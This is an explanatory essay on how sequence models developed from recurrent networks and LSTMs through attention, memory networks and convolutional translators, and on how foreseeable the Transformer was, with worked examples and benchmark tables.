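# How far architectural breakthroughs in deep learning can be foreseen: from recurrent networks to the Transformer

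## How did neural networks process sequences before attention?

Google researchers introduced the Transformer, a type of neural network, in 2017. Within a few years it displaced recurrent neural networks, which had handled most language tasks until then, and most large language models now use it or a variant of it. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) covers Transformers in chapter 7 and recurrent networks only in chapter 14, in the second volume. How much of this change a well-informed person could have foreseen depends first on what researchers understood about recurrent networks and their faults.

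A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To train it, a program feeds the network examples, measures the error of its output and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The network's architecture determines which quantities it computes, in what order, and which feed into which. Performance also depends on the training data, the training method and the network's size, and a gain from one of these is easily credited to the architecture. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) describes a translation system whose architecture was two recurrent networks with four layers each. The training data were 12 million pairs of English and French sentences, the method was a plain form of gradient descent on batches of 128 sentences, and the system had 384 million parameters.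 Reversing the order of the words in every English sentence improved the translations markedly, although it changed only the data.

### Recurrence and the hidden state

Sentences vary in length, but an ordinary neural network takes an input of fixed size. Early neural language models, which predict the next word of a text, therefore used only a fixed number of preceding words. Gundersen illustrates this limitation in *A History of Large Language Models* with a line from Virginia Woolf, "Intellectual freedom depends upon material things". With a window of two words, the model's input no longer includes "intellectual" when it predicts the word after "depends".

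A recurrent network has no window. It processes the sequence one step at a time and carries along a hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers that serves as its record of everything so far. In the simplest version, each step updates the state by the rule

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b)

Here x_t is the current word, written as a list of numbers, and h_(t-1) is the state from the previous step. W and U are tables of weights (matrices), and b is a list of constants. The function tanh maps every number to a value between -1 and 1.

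Take the sentence "dogs chase cats". The state h_0 starts as a list of zeros, so after "dogs" the network holds h_1 = tanh(W x_1 + b), which reflects that word alone. At "chase" it computes h_2 = tanh(W x_2 + U h_1 + b), a blend of the new word with what h_1 carried over. At "cats" it computes h_3 from x_3 and h_2 in the same way. Written out in full, the last state is

h_3 = tanh(W x_3 + U tanh(W x_2 + U tanh(W x_1 + b) + b) + b)

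"Dogs" has passed through U twice and "chase" once, so "cats chase dogs" would produce a different final state from the same words. Every step uses the same W, U and b, so the network can process a sentence of any length, and the state stays the same size throughout.

To predict the next word, a further layer turns the current state into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. These predictions are usually scored by perplexity, which is the geometric average of the inverse probabilities the model gives to the words of a test text. If a model gives the three words of a sentence the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. The model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and scores are comparable only on the same text with the same vocabulary. *Quasi-Recurrent Neural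 Networks* (Bradbury, Merity and colleagues, 2016) reports that a recurrent network with 20 million parameters had reached 82.7 in 2014 on the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of English text. The paper's own model of similar size reached 78.3.

### Vanishing gradients and the LSTM

Training a recurrent network means working out how much each earlier step contributed to a later error. The standard procedure, backpropagation through time, treats the network as one very deep network with a layer for each word and sends the error signal backwards through the layers. Each step back multiplies the signal by a factor that depends on U and the slope of tanh. If the factor is 0.9, about a third of the signal is left after ten steps and only about 0.00003 of it after 100, so the correction from the first word is tiny compared with those from recent words. This is called the vanishing gradient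 problem. A factor of 1.1 causes the opposite problem, because 100 steps magnify the signal almost 14,000 times.

In a real network the factor is a matrix, but the same reasoning applies. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out the conditions for a simplified network without the squashing function. Long-range signals vanish if the largest eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix (roughly, the most the matrix stretches any direction it doesn't turn) is below 1 in absolute value, and they can explode only if it is above 1. The squashing function usually makes the fading worse, because the slope of tanh is at most 1 and that of the logistic sigmoid, the other common choice, is at most 1/4. Explosions have a simple fix: shrink the gradient whenever it passes a threshold. Vanishing was harder to fix by adjusting the training.

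By then the problem was two decades old. Sepp Hochreiter had analysed it in a thesis of 1991, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, answered it with a change of architecture, the LSTM. Its core is a memory cell that each step adds to, where the simple network would transform the whole state:

s_t = s_(t-1) + i_t × g_t

The cell's old content s_(t-1) has a weight of exactly 1.0, so the factor for each step back along this path is 1, and the product over 100 steps is still 1. The term g_t is new content, and the input gate i_t, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step, controls how much of it enters the cell. An output gate controls how much of the cell's content the rest of the network receives. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber needed the gates because a single fixed weight could not both let in the inputs worth storing and keep out the irrelevant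 ones that come later. On artificial tasks, their network learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

The original cell had no means of clearing itself. Later versions added a forget gate f_t, which multiplies the old content:

s_t = f_t × s_(t-1) + i_t × g_t

This brings back a repeated factor, but the network can learn to control it. A gate held at 0.99 preserves 0.37 of the signal over 100 steps, while a gate held at 0.9 preserves only 0.00003, as before. So the LSTM reduces the vanishing gradient problem but doesn't eliminate it. Gates still made a large difference in practice. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) introduced a simpler unit with two gates and reported that plain tanh units, which have no gates, gave no meaningful result.

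### The encoder-decoder

Translation is harder because the output differs from the input in length and often in word order. In 2014 several groups addressed this with a pair of networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the source sentence word by word without producing any output words, then passes its final hidden state to the decoder. The decoder writes the translation one word at a time, using each word as input for the next, until it emits an end-of-sentence symbol. Cho and colleagues used such a pair to score phrases inside an older, statistical translation system. Sutskever and colleagues translated whole sentences directly, passing each sentence from encoder to decoder as 8,000 numbers.

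Researchers measured the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much a machine translation overlaps with human translations of the same text. It counts matching words and short runs of words, usually up to four, and penalises output that is too short. Five LSTM systems working together scored 34.8 on a standard English-to-French test, against 33.3 for a conventional system that built translations from a table of phrases. Small differences in BLEU are somewhat unreliable because the score depends on how it is computed. Sutskever and colleagues noted that the best existing system scored 37.0 by their own calculation and 35.8 on the competition's website.

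### Two weaknesses, and who knew about them

The encoder-decoder encodes every sentence as a vector (a list of numbers) of the same size, whether the sentence has five words or fifty. Researchers suspected almost at once that this was a problem for long sentences. In September 2014, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) reported in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* that their system scored 20.99 BLEU on sentences of 10 to 20 words but only 13.92 on sentences of all lengths. A phrase-based system scored 32.00 and 33.30 on the same two sets, so the drop was not simply due to long sentences being harder to translate. Their "most obvious explanatory hypothesis" was that the vector lacked the capacity for a long sentence. In the same month, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) called the fixed-length vector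 a bottleneck and proposed attention, which lets the decoder look back at all the encoder's states.

Short training sentences and rare words also contributed to the low scores, which complicates the evidence for this diagnosis. Cho and colleagues had trained only on sentences of up to 30 words. When Bahdanau and colleagues raised the limit to 50 words, the score of the same kind of encoder-decoder rose from 13.93 to 17.82 with no change to the architecture, though its quality still fell steeply on long sentences. On sentences with no words outside the system's vocabulary, the gap between short sentences and all sentences shrank from seven points to under four.

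Sutskever and colleagues were surprised to find that their LSTM had no difficulty with long sentences. They credited reversing the order of the source words, which cut perplexity from 5.8 to 4.7 and raised BLEU from 25.9 to 30.6 for a single network. Reversal leaves the average distance between a word and its translation unchanged, but it puts the first few words of the source close to the first few words of the translation, which gives training an easy place to start. Since reversal helped without enlarging the vector, at least part of the trouble with long sentences lay in learning across many steps, which a bigger vector would not have fixed. A careful reader in late 2014 could have concluded that long sentences were a problem and still been unsure which fault of the architecture was to blame.

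Recurrent networks were also slow to train, for a reason nobody disputed. The graphics processors (GPUs) on which researchers train neural networks get their speed from carrying out thousands of operations at once. But a recurrent network needs h_99 before it can compute h_100, and the tanh in between rules out the algebra that would let it skip ahead. Hwang and Sung (2015) describe this obstacle in *Single stream parallelization of generalized LSTM-like RNNs on a GPU*. Researchers commonly worked around it by processing many texts in parallel, but memory was limited, so adding texts left fewer time steps for each and restricted the long memory that LSTMs were designed to provide. In Hwang and Sung's experiments, a GPU processed 1,024 time steps per batch. Split among 64 parallel texts, that left 16 steps for each, and error signals could reach back no more than 31 steps.

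Sutskever and colleagues had met the same obstacle. One GPU processed about 1,700 words a second, too slow for their purposes, so they gave each of the four layers its own GPU and used four more for the output vocabulary. The eight GPUs processed 6,300 words a second, less than four times as many as one GPU, and training took about ten days.

How much recurrence slowed a network depended on the task. Bradbury and colleagues built a network that moved the matrix multiplications out of the step-by-step loop and left only a light recurrence inside it. Their layer ran almost 17 times as fast as an LSTM layer on batches of 8 sequences with 512 steps each, but only 1.3 times as fast on batches of 256. Researchers who worked with short sentences in large batches therefore had little speed to gain by giving up recurrence.

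By the end of 2016, researchers commonly complained that processing sequences one step at a time was slow. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, objected that neural Turing machines, which attach an external memory to a network, were slow to run and hard to train because they were sequential. Gehring, Auli and Grangier (2016), in *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the recurrent encoder with convolutions, small filters that process every stretch of neighbouring words at the same time. Hwang and Sung described the same obstacle, although they wanted to make recurrent networks faster rather than replace them, and so had less interest in making the design look bad.

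In October 2016, *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time*, by Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues at DeepMind, gave the fullest list of requirements for a successor, before presenting its own convolutional design. Running time should grow only in proportion to the length of the text, and the operations should preferably run in parallel along it. The representation of the source should grow with the source, so that the network need not memorise a sentence before translating it. The path that a signal travels between any two words should be short, however far apart they are. In the plain encoder-decoder, that path could be as long as the source and the translation together, or about forty steps for a pair of twenty-word sentences. The list closely anticipates the Transformer except for the first requirement, which the Transformer fails because it compares every position with every other,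 so its work grows with the square of the length.

### Need, parts and outcome

That mismatch is a reason to distinguish three things a person might foresee about a new architecture. The first is the need for it, which means knowing that a change is wanted and what it should fix. Kalchbrenner and colleagues foresaw this the year before the Transformer appeared. The second is the ideas the new design will use. Anyone who had read Bahdanau and colleagues knew of attention, the Transformer's central component, nearly three years early. The third is which design will win. To foresee that in late 2016, a forecaster would have had to pick a network built on attention over both convolutional networks and the faster recurrent networks that were then appearing.

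## How did attention enter recurrent networks?

Attention, which later became the core of the Transformer, began as an addition to recurrent networks. Graves (2013) used an early version in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, training an LSTM to convert a line of text into the pen movements for writing it by hand. The pen trace has on average about 25 times as many steps as the text has characters, and the number of steps per letter varies with the writer's style, size and speed, so the network has to keep track of which letter it is writing.

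Graves first tried an earlier design of his, the RNN transducer, in which two recurrent networks process the two sequences separately and then combine their outputs. The first results were discouraging. He then gave the LSTM a "soft window" that slides along the text. At each step t the network lays ten bell-shaped curves over the character positions and chooses the centre, width and height of each. The sum of the curves at position u is the weight φ(t,u) of the character there, and the network receives the weighted sum

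w_t = Σ_u φ(t,u) c_u

where c_u is a vector that stands for the character at position u. If most of the weight lies on the "n" of "under" and a little on the "d", the network receives mostly "n" with a trace of "d".

These weights depend only on position. The network computes each new centre by adding a positive number to the old one, so the window can only move forward, which suits handwriting because the pen writes the letters in order. The squared error of the predicted pen positions was 44% lower than that of the best network without a window. But the network without a window had no access to the text, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the window from the effect of having the text.

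### Searching the source sentence

Languages order their words differently, so a translator often has to jump around in the source. Bahdanau and colleagues considered a window that only moves forward a severe limitation for translation, and they used the content of the encoder's vectors to determine the weights instead. Their encoder uses two recurrent networks to read the source sentence in opposite directions. For each source word j, the model joins the two hidden states into one vector h_j, which describes the word and its context on both sides. The model keeps all these vectors, so a longer sentence has more of them.

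Before the decoder writes word i of the translation, its hidden state is s_(i-1). The model first computes a score for how well each source word matches that state:

e_ij = v · tanh(W s_(i-1) + U h_j)

W and U are matrices of weights and v is a vector of weights, all learned in training. The dot stands for the dot product: multiply the matching entries of two vectors and add up the results. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

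a_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

Finally, the model averages the source vectors with these weights:

c_i = Σ_j a_ij h_j

The decoder computes its next state s_i from its previous state, the last word it wrote and this context vector c_i.

For a worked example, take the source "the black cat" and suppose that the decoder has written "le" and should now write "chat". Bahdanau and colleagues used source vectors of 2,000 numbers, but two are enough here. Let v be (2, 2), let W and U leave every vector unchanged, and let the decoder's state be (1, 0). If the vector for "cat" is (-1, 1), adding the state gives (0, 1), the tanh gives (0, 0.76), and the score is 2 × 0 + 2 × 0.76 = 1.52. The same steps for all three words give:

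| Source word | Vector h_j | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (-1, -1) | -1.52 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| black | (1, -1) | 0.40 | 1.50 | 0.24 |
| cat | (-1, 1) | 1.52 | 4.59 | 0.73 |

The context vector is 0.03 × (-1, -1) + 0.24 × (1, -1) + 0.73 × (-1, 1), or about (-0.52, 0.46). It points roughly the same way as the vector for "cat", with some of "black" mixed in. Suppose writing "chat" changes the decoder's state to (0, 1). The weights of "black" and "cat" then swap, so the decoder can go back one word in the source to write "noir".

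The training data doesn't need to mark which words correspond. Every step is smooth, so training can use translation errors to adjust v, W and U along with the rest of the model. The model must compute one score for every pair of source and target words, or 400 scores when both sentences have 20 words. Bahdanau and colleagues thought this acceptable for translation, where most sentences have 15 to 40 words, but warned that it might limit the method's use in other tasks.

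### The translation experiment

Bahdanau and colleagues trained their models on 348 million words of English-French text and tested them on 3,003 sentences from news articles. They compared the attention model with a plain encoder-decoder and with Moses, a phrase-based system that also used another 418 million words of text in a single language. The neural models had a vocabulary of only the 30,000 most frequent words in each language. The table gives BLEU scores for the whole test set and for sentences in which every word was in the vocabulary.

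| System | Longest training sentence | All sentences | No unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| With attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Encoder-decoder | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, trained longer | 50 words | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | – | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Attention added between 7.6 and 8.9 points on the whole test set. The attention model trained on sentences of up to 30 words beat the plain model trained on sentences of up to 50. Moses still scored almost five points higher than the best neural model on the whole test set, but the two scored about the same on sentences without unknown words. Most of the remaining gap therefore came from the small vocabulary, which attention did not address.

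The largest differences were on long sentences. Unlike the plain model, the attention model trained on the longer sentences showed no decline even at 50 words or more. One test sentence defines an admitting privilege as a doctor's right to admit patients, "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The attention model translated the whole sentence correctly, while the plain model translated the first part correctly but ended with "based on his state of health".

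The attention model also had a second encoder network, which read the sentence backwards, so the comparison did not perfectly isolate the effect of attention. But the model's better results did not come from more training. The two models limited to sentences of up to 50 words each trained for about 110 hours on the same type of GPU, and the attention model made 288,000 weight updates, compared with 600,000 for the plain model.

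The result fits the diagnosis that the fixed-size vector was too small for long sentences, but doesn't prove it. Attention also connects every source word directly to every word of the translation, so error signals no longer have to travel back through the whole decoder to reach the source. Because attention eased both possible causes of the trouble with long sentences at once, the experiment did not show how much each had mattered.

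### How Bahdanau reached the idea

Years later Dzmitry Bahdanau described the work to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in an account that Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?* summarises and partly quotes. Bahdanau had come to Yoshua Bengio's laboratory as an intern and was sceptical at first that a vector could represent a sequence of words. His first plan for getting around the bottleneck used two cursors, one moving through the source and one through the translation. It was inspired by Graves's RNN transducer, which had disappointed Graves on handwriting. Bahdanau found it impractical for translation and too complex to finish during the internship.

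He then tried cursors that moved through the two sentences in step, which amounts to attention with fixed weights along the diagonal, and this worked but was inelegant. The third idea was to let the decoder learn where to put the cursor. It came partly from English exercises at school, where his gaze had moved back and forth between the text and his translation. He implemented the search as a softmax followed by a weighted average, and it worked "from the very first try". Bahdanau's model ran on one GPU, and the group hurried to publish because they knew that Sutskever's team at Google was somewhat ahead with an LSTM on eight.

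Bahdanau called the model RNNsearch, and Bengio added the word "attention" in one of the last revisions. Bengio told Turing Post that he knew of earlier networks that attended to parts of an image. He compared the plain encoder-decoder to someone who reads a whole book in French and then writes the English version from memory.

Bahdanau knew which fault he wanted to fix, but he still went through two other designs before he found the one that lasted. A forecaster who had identified the same fault in early 2014 could reasonably have expected either of the first two to succeed.

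### Memories and pointers

In October 2014, a month after Bahdanau and colleagues' paper, two more groups published networks that retrieve information from a store of vectors. Bahdanau says neither influenced his work. The two groups also seem to have worked independently of each other. The blog post *Memory Networks Weston et al. 2015* (2016) raised the question of whether adding a memory to neural networks was "an idea whose time has come".

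One of the two came from DeepMind. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) connected a network, the controller, to a memory of 128 vectors that it could read and write. To read by content, the controller produces a vector called a key. The machine compares the key with every memory vector, turns the similarities into weights with a softmax and returns the weighted average. A second mechanism can shift the weights to neighbouring locations, so the controller can step through the memory in order. Attention here applies to what the network has stored, whereas Bahdanau's decoder attended to the encoder's representation of a source sentence.

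Graves and colleagues trained the machine to copy random sequences of up to 20 items. It could then copy 120 items with few mistakes, though one duplicated item pushed everything after it out of place. An ordinary LSTM failed soon after 20 items. In another task, the network was given a list and then one item from it, and had to produce the next item in the list. The machine learned this almost perfectly within about 30,000 training episodes, while the LSTM still made errors after a million.

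In that second task, a controller with no hidden state of its own learned faster than an LSTM controller. This was an early sign that a good memory could partly replace a recurrent state. The machine as a whole was still recurrent, because it took its input one step at a time and carried the memory's contents from each step to the next.

The other group, Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014) at Facebook, built a system in *Memory Networks* that stored statements and consulted them to answer questions. At each lookup it picked the single best match, whereas Bahdanau's model took a weighted average. An error signal can't pass through that kind of choice, so the training data had to mark which statements supported each answer.

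Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, removed that requirement by replacing the hard choice with a softmax. The model turns each stored sentence or word into two vectors, m_i for matching and r_i for content. With u as the vector for the question, a lookup works as follows:

p_i = exp(u · m_i) / Σ_k exp(u · m_k)

o = Σ_i p_i r_i

The model adds the result o to u and uses the sum as the question for the next lookup. If it has stored the statements that Sam picked up an apple, walked into the bedroom and dropped the apple, it can work out where the apple is by finding Sam in one lookup and the bedroom in another. The lookup ignores the order of the statements, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues added to each statement a learned vector for its position in time. On 20 artificial question-answering tasks with 1,000 training problems each, the average error fell from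 25.8% with one lookup to 13.3% with three. The error was 51.3% for an LSTM and 6.7% for a memory network trained with the supporting statements marked.

They also used the model to predict the next word of a text. It attended to a fixed number of preceding words, up to 200, and made up to seven lookups. The only remaining recurrence was in the chain of lookups, since no hidden state passed from word to word. On the Penn Treebank it reached a perplexity of 111, against 115 for a tuned LSTM with a hidden layer of 100 units. On average, the attention weights were spread roughly evenly over the stored words and did not fade with distance, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggested might explain the gain. A reader in 2015 still had good reason to be unimpressed, because a larger recurrent network had already reached 82.7.

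That model combined much of what the Transformer would use two years later: dot-product scores, a softmax, separate vectors for matching and content, position vectors, and repeated lookups, with each result added to the vector used for the lookup. The main difference was that the stored words did not attend to one another, so their vectors stayed the same from one lookup to the next and only the question's vector changed.

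Attention could also serve as the output of a network. In *Pointer Networks*, Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015) studied problems whose answer is a selection from the input. One example is finding the convex hull of a set of points, meaning the corners of the smallest convex polygon that contains them all. A plain LSTM encoder-decoder did worse when the hull's points came late in the input. Adding attention gave the decoder access to all the points at any time, and Vinyals and colleagues noticed that the attention weights were already "pointing" at the right answer. They therefore dropped the weighted average and used the weights as the probabilities of choosing each point.

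On sets of 50 points, the plain LSTM found the exact hull in 1.9% of cases, the LSTM with attention in 38.9% and the pointer network in 72.6%. When a single pointer network trained on sets of 5 to 50 points was given 500, it found the exact hull only 1.3% of the time, but its answers covered 99.2% of the correct area. The pointer network still used an LSTM encoder to read the points one by one and an LSTM decoder to produce the state that it compared with them.

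In 2015, Luong and colleagues simplified the scoring used in translation. Instead of using Bahdanau's small network with a tanh, the score can be the dot product of the decoder's state and the encoder's state, s · h_j. For example, a decoder state of (1, 2) and an encoder state of (3, 1) would score 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. The dot product needs no extra weights, and a GPU can compute many such scores in a single matrix multiplication. The encoder and decoder were both still recurrent, and the decoder attended to the encoder's hidden states. This combination was still in use in 2018, when *Stack-Pointer Networks for Dependency Parsing* cited both Bahdanau and Luong for attention, listed the dot product as one way to score, and described pointer networks with a recurrent encoder and decoder.

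### An aid to recurrence

Researchers at the time described attention and memory as improvements to recurrent networks. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced their attention mechanism as "an extension to the encoder–decoder model", and Vinyals and colleagues wrote that it had "augmented the decoder". Graves and colleagues wanted to "enrich the capabilities of standard recurrent networks". According to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015), the neural Turing machine "extends recurrent neural networks with an addressable external memory". *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory* (2016) listed Bahdanau's attention among architectures with an external memory, next to neural Turing machines and memory networks.

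Sukhbaatar and colleagues presented their model as "a novel recurrent neural network (RNN) architecture", although they had the best reason to describe it differently, since it no longer stepped through the text. They explained that the recurrence ran over the lookups instead of the words. They worried that soft lookups would not scale to larger memories and planned to try hashing or attention at several scales.

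This wording is only weak evidence of what researchers thought possible, because people who publish an improvement usually describe it in terms of what they improved. Bahdanau gave more direct evidence when he told Karpathy, looking back, that he "did not have the foresight" to see that attention could be the core operation of a network. When he saw the Transformer paper, he immediately told his labmates that recurrent networks were dead.

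## What showed, before June 2017, that attention could work without recurrence?

Even in translation, attention was becoming popular but was not yet the default choice in late 2015, according to Gundersen's reading of the literature. Most models that used it were recurrent. Over the next year and a half, several groups published results that bear on whether recurrence was necessary.

One early result came from artificial tests of how many steps back a recurrent network could remember something. Recurrent networks had managed sequences of at most a few hundred to a few thousand steps, depending on the network. *Feed-Forward Networks with Attention Can Solve Some Long-Term Memory Problems* (2015) tested a network without recurrence that took an attention-weighted average over all the steps. This network quickly solved the tests at every length tried, up to 10,000 steps. A plain average did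 clearly worse, although the attention weights added only 101 parameters to 10,501. The attention-weighted average is the same whatever order the steps come in, so the result was weak evidence about language, where word order matters.

### Judging sentence pairs with attention alone

Six months later, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, tried attention without recurrence on real sentences. The task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose the first sentence describes Bob, who is in his room and cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning outside. "Bob is awake" follows from it, and "It is sunny outside" contradicts it. Both answers come from matching small parts of the sentences, "cannot sleep" with "awake" and "thunder and lightning" with "sunny". Most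 researchers were building LSTMs or convolutional networks to represent the meaning of whole sentences, but Parikh and colleagues argued that matching parts would often be enough.

Their model takes ready-made word vectors, a_i for the first sentence and b_j for the second, and processes them in three steps.

The first step, "attend", scores every pair of words with a dot product:

e_ij = F(a_i) · F(b_j)

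F is a small feed-forward network, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers without any loop. A softmax and a weighted average, as in Bahdanau's model, then give β_i, the part of the second sentence that matches word i of the first. The model matches each word of the second sentence to the first in the same way. Because F processes each word separately, it runs 40 times for two 20-word sentences, rather than once for each of the 400 word pairs.

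The second step, "compare", joins each word's vector to its match and feeds both to another small network:

v_i = G([a_i, β_i])

For "sunny", the match would consist mostly of "thunder" and "lightning", and G can learn to produce a vector that signals a conflict. In the third step, "aggregate", the model adds up these vectors for each sentence, and a final network predicts one of the three labels from the two sums. Shuffling the words of both sentences would leave the answer unchanged, because the calculation doesn't depend on word order.

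A second version added self-attention, in which the words of a sentence first attend to one another. The score for two words is a dot product plus a learned number that depends on how far apart they are, with one shared number for all distances above ten words. The model then represents each word by its own vector joined to an average of the sentence's word vectors, weighted according to these scores. This version used self-attention without recurrence a year before the Transformer, though only in a single layer.

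Parikh and colleagues trained their model on about 549,000 sentence pairs from the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) dataset and tested it on 9,824. The parameter counts below exclude the word vectors.

| Model | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoders, no attention | 3.0 million | 80.6% |
| LSTM with attention | 252,000 | 83.5% |
| LSTM that matches word by word | 1.9 million | 86.1% |
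| LSTM with self-attention | 3.4 million | 86.3% |
| Attention only, no word order | 382,000 | 86.3% |
| Attention only, with self-attention | 582,000 | 86.8% |

The version that ignored word order matched the best LSTM's accuracy with about a ninth of its parameters. Adding self-attention raised accuracy by half a percentage point, or about 49 more correct answers. The model could also process all the words of a sentence at once. Parikh and colleagues calculated that its total computation grew no faster than an LSTM's as long as sentences had fewer words than the vectors had entries, which was true of SNLI, but they did not report measured speeds.

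The errors show how much the result depended on the test. In one pair, the first sentence describes horses pulling a carriage that holds people and a dog, and the second is "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog". Both attention models wrongly classified the second sentence as following from the first, while the LSTM that matches word by word correctly classified it as a contradiction. All three models failed on another pair that depends on word order, "A band playing with fans watching" and "A band watches the fans play". A model that ignores order can equal the best LSTM only if order seldom decides the answer, or if the LSTMs make little use of it. Either way, SNLI was a poor test of what recurrence contributes to language processing. Parikh and colleagues qualified their conclusion about the value of matching words with the phrase "at least for this task".

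Recurrent networks also regained the lead on SNLI. *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Ling and Jiang, 2016) reported that carefully designed LSTMs could beat all previous models, and that adding information about grammatical structure raised the result to 88.6%. Someone following only the SNLI rankings would have seen the attention-only model as a remarkably small network that had briefly held first place.

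### Self-attention inside recurrent networks

The idea of letting the words of a sentence attend to one another came to Parikh and colleagues from Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, who had built it into an LSTM. Cheng and colleagues doubted that an LSTM's state could summarise a long text. Their network keeps the hidden state and the cell contents from every earlier word. At each new word it computes attention weights over the earlier ones and updates the cell with

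s_t = f_t × m_t + i_t × g_t

Here m_t is the weighted average of all the earlier cell contents. An ordinary LSTM would have s_(t-1) in its place.

On the Penn Treebank this lowered perplexity from 115 to 108 for networks with one layer of 300 units, and three layers reached 102. These models were small, and a larger recurrent network had already done much better. Cheng and colleagues also produced the 3.4-million-parameter LSTM in the table above, but cautioned about its accuracy because it had far more parameters than competing models. The change did not make the network faster, because the weights at each word depend on the average from the word before. The network still has to process words in order, and it does more computation at every step.

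Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, put attention on top of an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions. They suspected that carrying a sentence's meaning through every time step was "relatively hard and not necessary". Their model represents the sentence with 30 different weighted averages of the hidden states. They called this self-attention, but the words do not attend to one another, because the weights come from 30 learned vectors that stay the same for every sentence.

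The model predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews with 64.2% accuracy. The same kind of LSTM scored 62.0% when it took the largest value of each entry across the words instead of using attention. The difference is about 44 reviews in a test set of 2,000. Much of the benefit came from a penalty that Lin and colleagues added to make the 30 averages focus on different words. Without it, accuracy fell to 61.7%, slightly below the LSTM without attention. In predicting the age group of Twitter users, attention raised accuracy from 77.4% to 79.3% without the penalty and to 80.5% with it.

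The least encouraging result for attention came in February 2017, in *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling*. Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues trained LSTM language models on 7,500 Wikipedia articles and let them attend to their own recent outputs. Their best design split each output into a key for computing the weights, a value for the weighted average, and a third part used only to predict the next word. It lowered perplexity to 75.8, from 85.2 for a plain LSTM with the same number of parameters.

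Almost none of this gain came from attending to distant words. Perplexity was 76.1 with a window of one earlier step and 75.8 with 15 steps, and the model mostly used the last five. Daniluk and colleagues also built a simpler network without attention that joined parts of its three most recent outputs, and it scored 75.9. They concluded that language models with attention fail to use long-range dependencies. Cheng and colleagues had also found that much of the attention in their network fell on recent words, which they thought natural because long-range dependencies are rare in language.

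Another explanation is that each LSTM output already contained a summary of the earlier text, so attending to older outputs could add little. The memory network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues fits this explanation, because it had no such summary and did attend to distant words. But it predicted text much worse than good recurrent networks, so a reader in 2017 could not tell whether attending to distant words was useful or a sign of a weaker model. Daniluk and colleagues' training method also sent error signals back only 20 steps, which may have made their models less likely to learn to use older text.

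### Translation without recurrence

Convolutional networks provided separate evidence, on a harder task, that recurrence was unnecessary. Kalchbrenner and colleagues introduced ByteNet, a translation network with neither recurrence nor attention, in the same October 2016 paper as their list of requirements. Each filter combines three positions in the text, which are adjacent in the first layer and 2, 4, 8 and 16 positions apart in later layers, so a signal can cross a long stretch of text in a few layers. The decoder sits directly on the encoder's output and reads it position by position. Since German sentences tend to be longer than English ones, the encoder produces an output 1.2 times as long as the source.

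ByteNet translated from English to German character by character and scored 23.75 BLEU. GNMT, Google's recurrent system, had eight LSTM layers in its encoder, eight in its decoder, and attention between them. It scored 22.62 on characters and 24.61 on pieces of words. ByteNet therefore showed that a network without recurrence could translate almost as well as the best recurrent system.

In May 2017, a month before the Transformer paper, Gehring, Auli and colleagues at Facebook published *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*. They wrote that no earlier network of this kind had improved on the best results on large benchmarks. Their network used convolutions in both the encoder and the decoder. To record word order, it added a learned vector for each position to the word vectors. It kept attention between the decoder and the encoder, using dot products to compute the scores, and applied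 it in every decoder layer. The table gives BLEU scores on the standard 2014 tests, taken from the paper's July 2017 revision.

| System | Design | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | Recurrent, with attention | 24.61 | 38.95 |
| ByteNet | Convolutional, no attention | 23.75 | – |
| Gehring and colleagues | Convolutional, with attention | 25.16 | 40.51 |
| LSTM with a mixture of experts | Recurrent | 26.03 | 40.56 |

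The last system sums the output of four "experts", and its scores come from single runs. The best single runs of Gehring and colleagues' network scored 25.39 on English–German and 40.70 on English–French. Recurrent networks therefore still had the best English–German result, while the two designs were about equal on English–French.

The convolutional network's speed was more impressive. GNMT took 3,028 seconds to translate 6,003 test sentences on a GPU. The convolutional network took 327 seconds on a less powerful GPU and 142 seconds on a newer one, with a higher BLEU score in both cases. Its advantage in training was smaller. The English-to-French model trained for 37 days on eight GPUs, about half the GPU time of a basic GNMT model.

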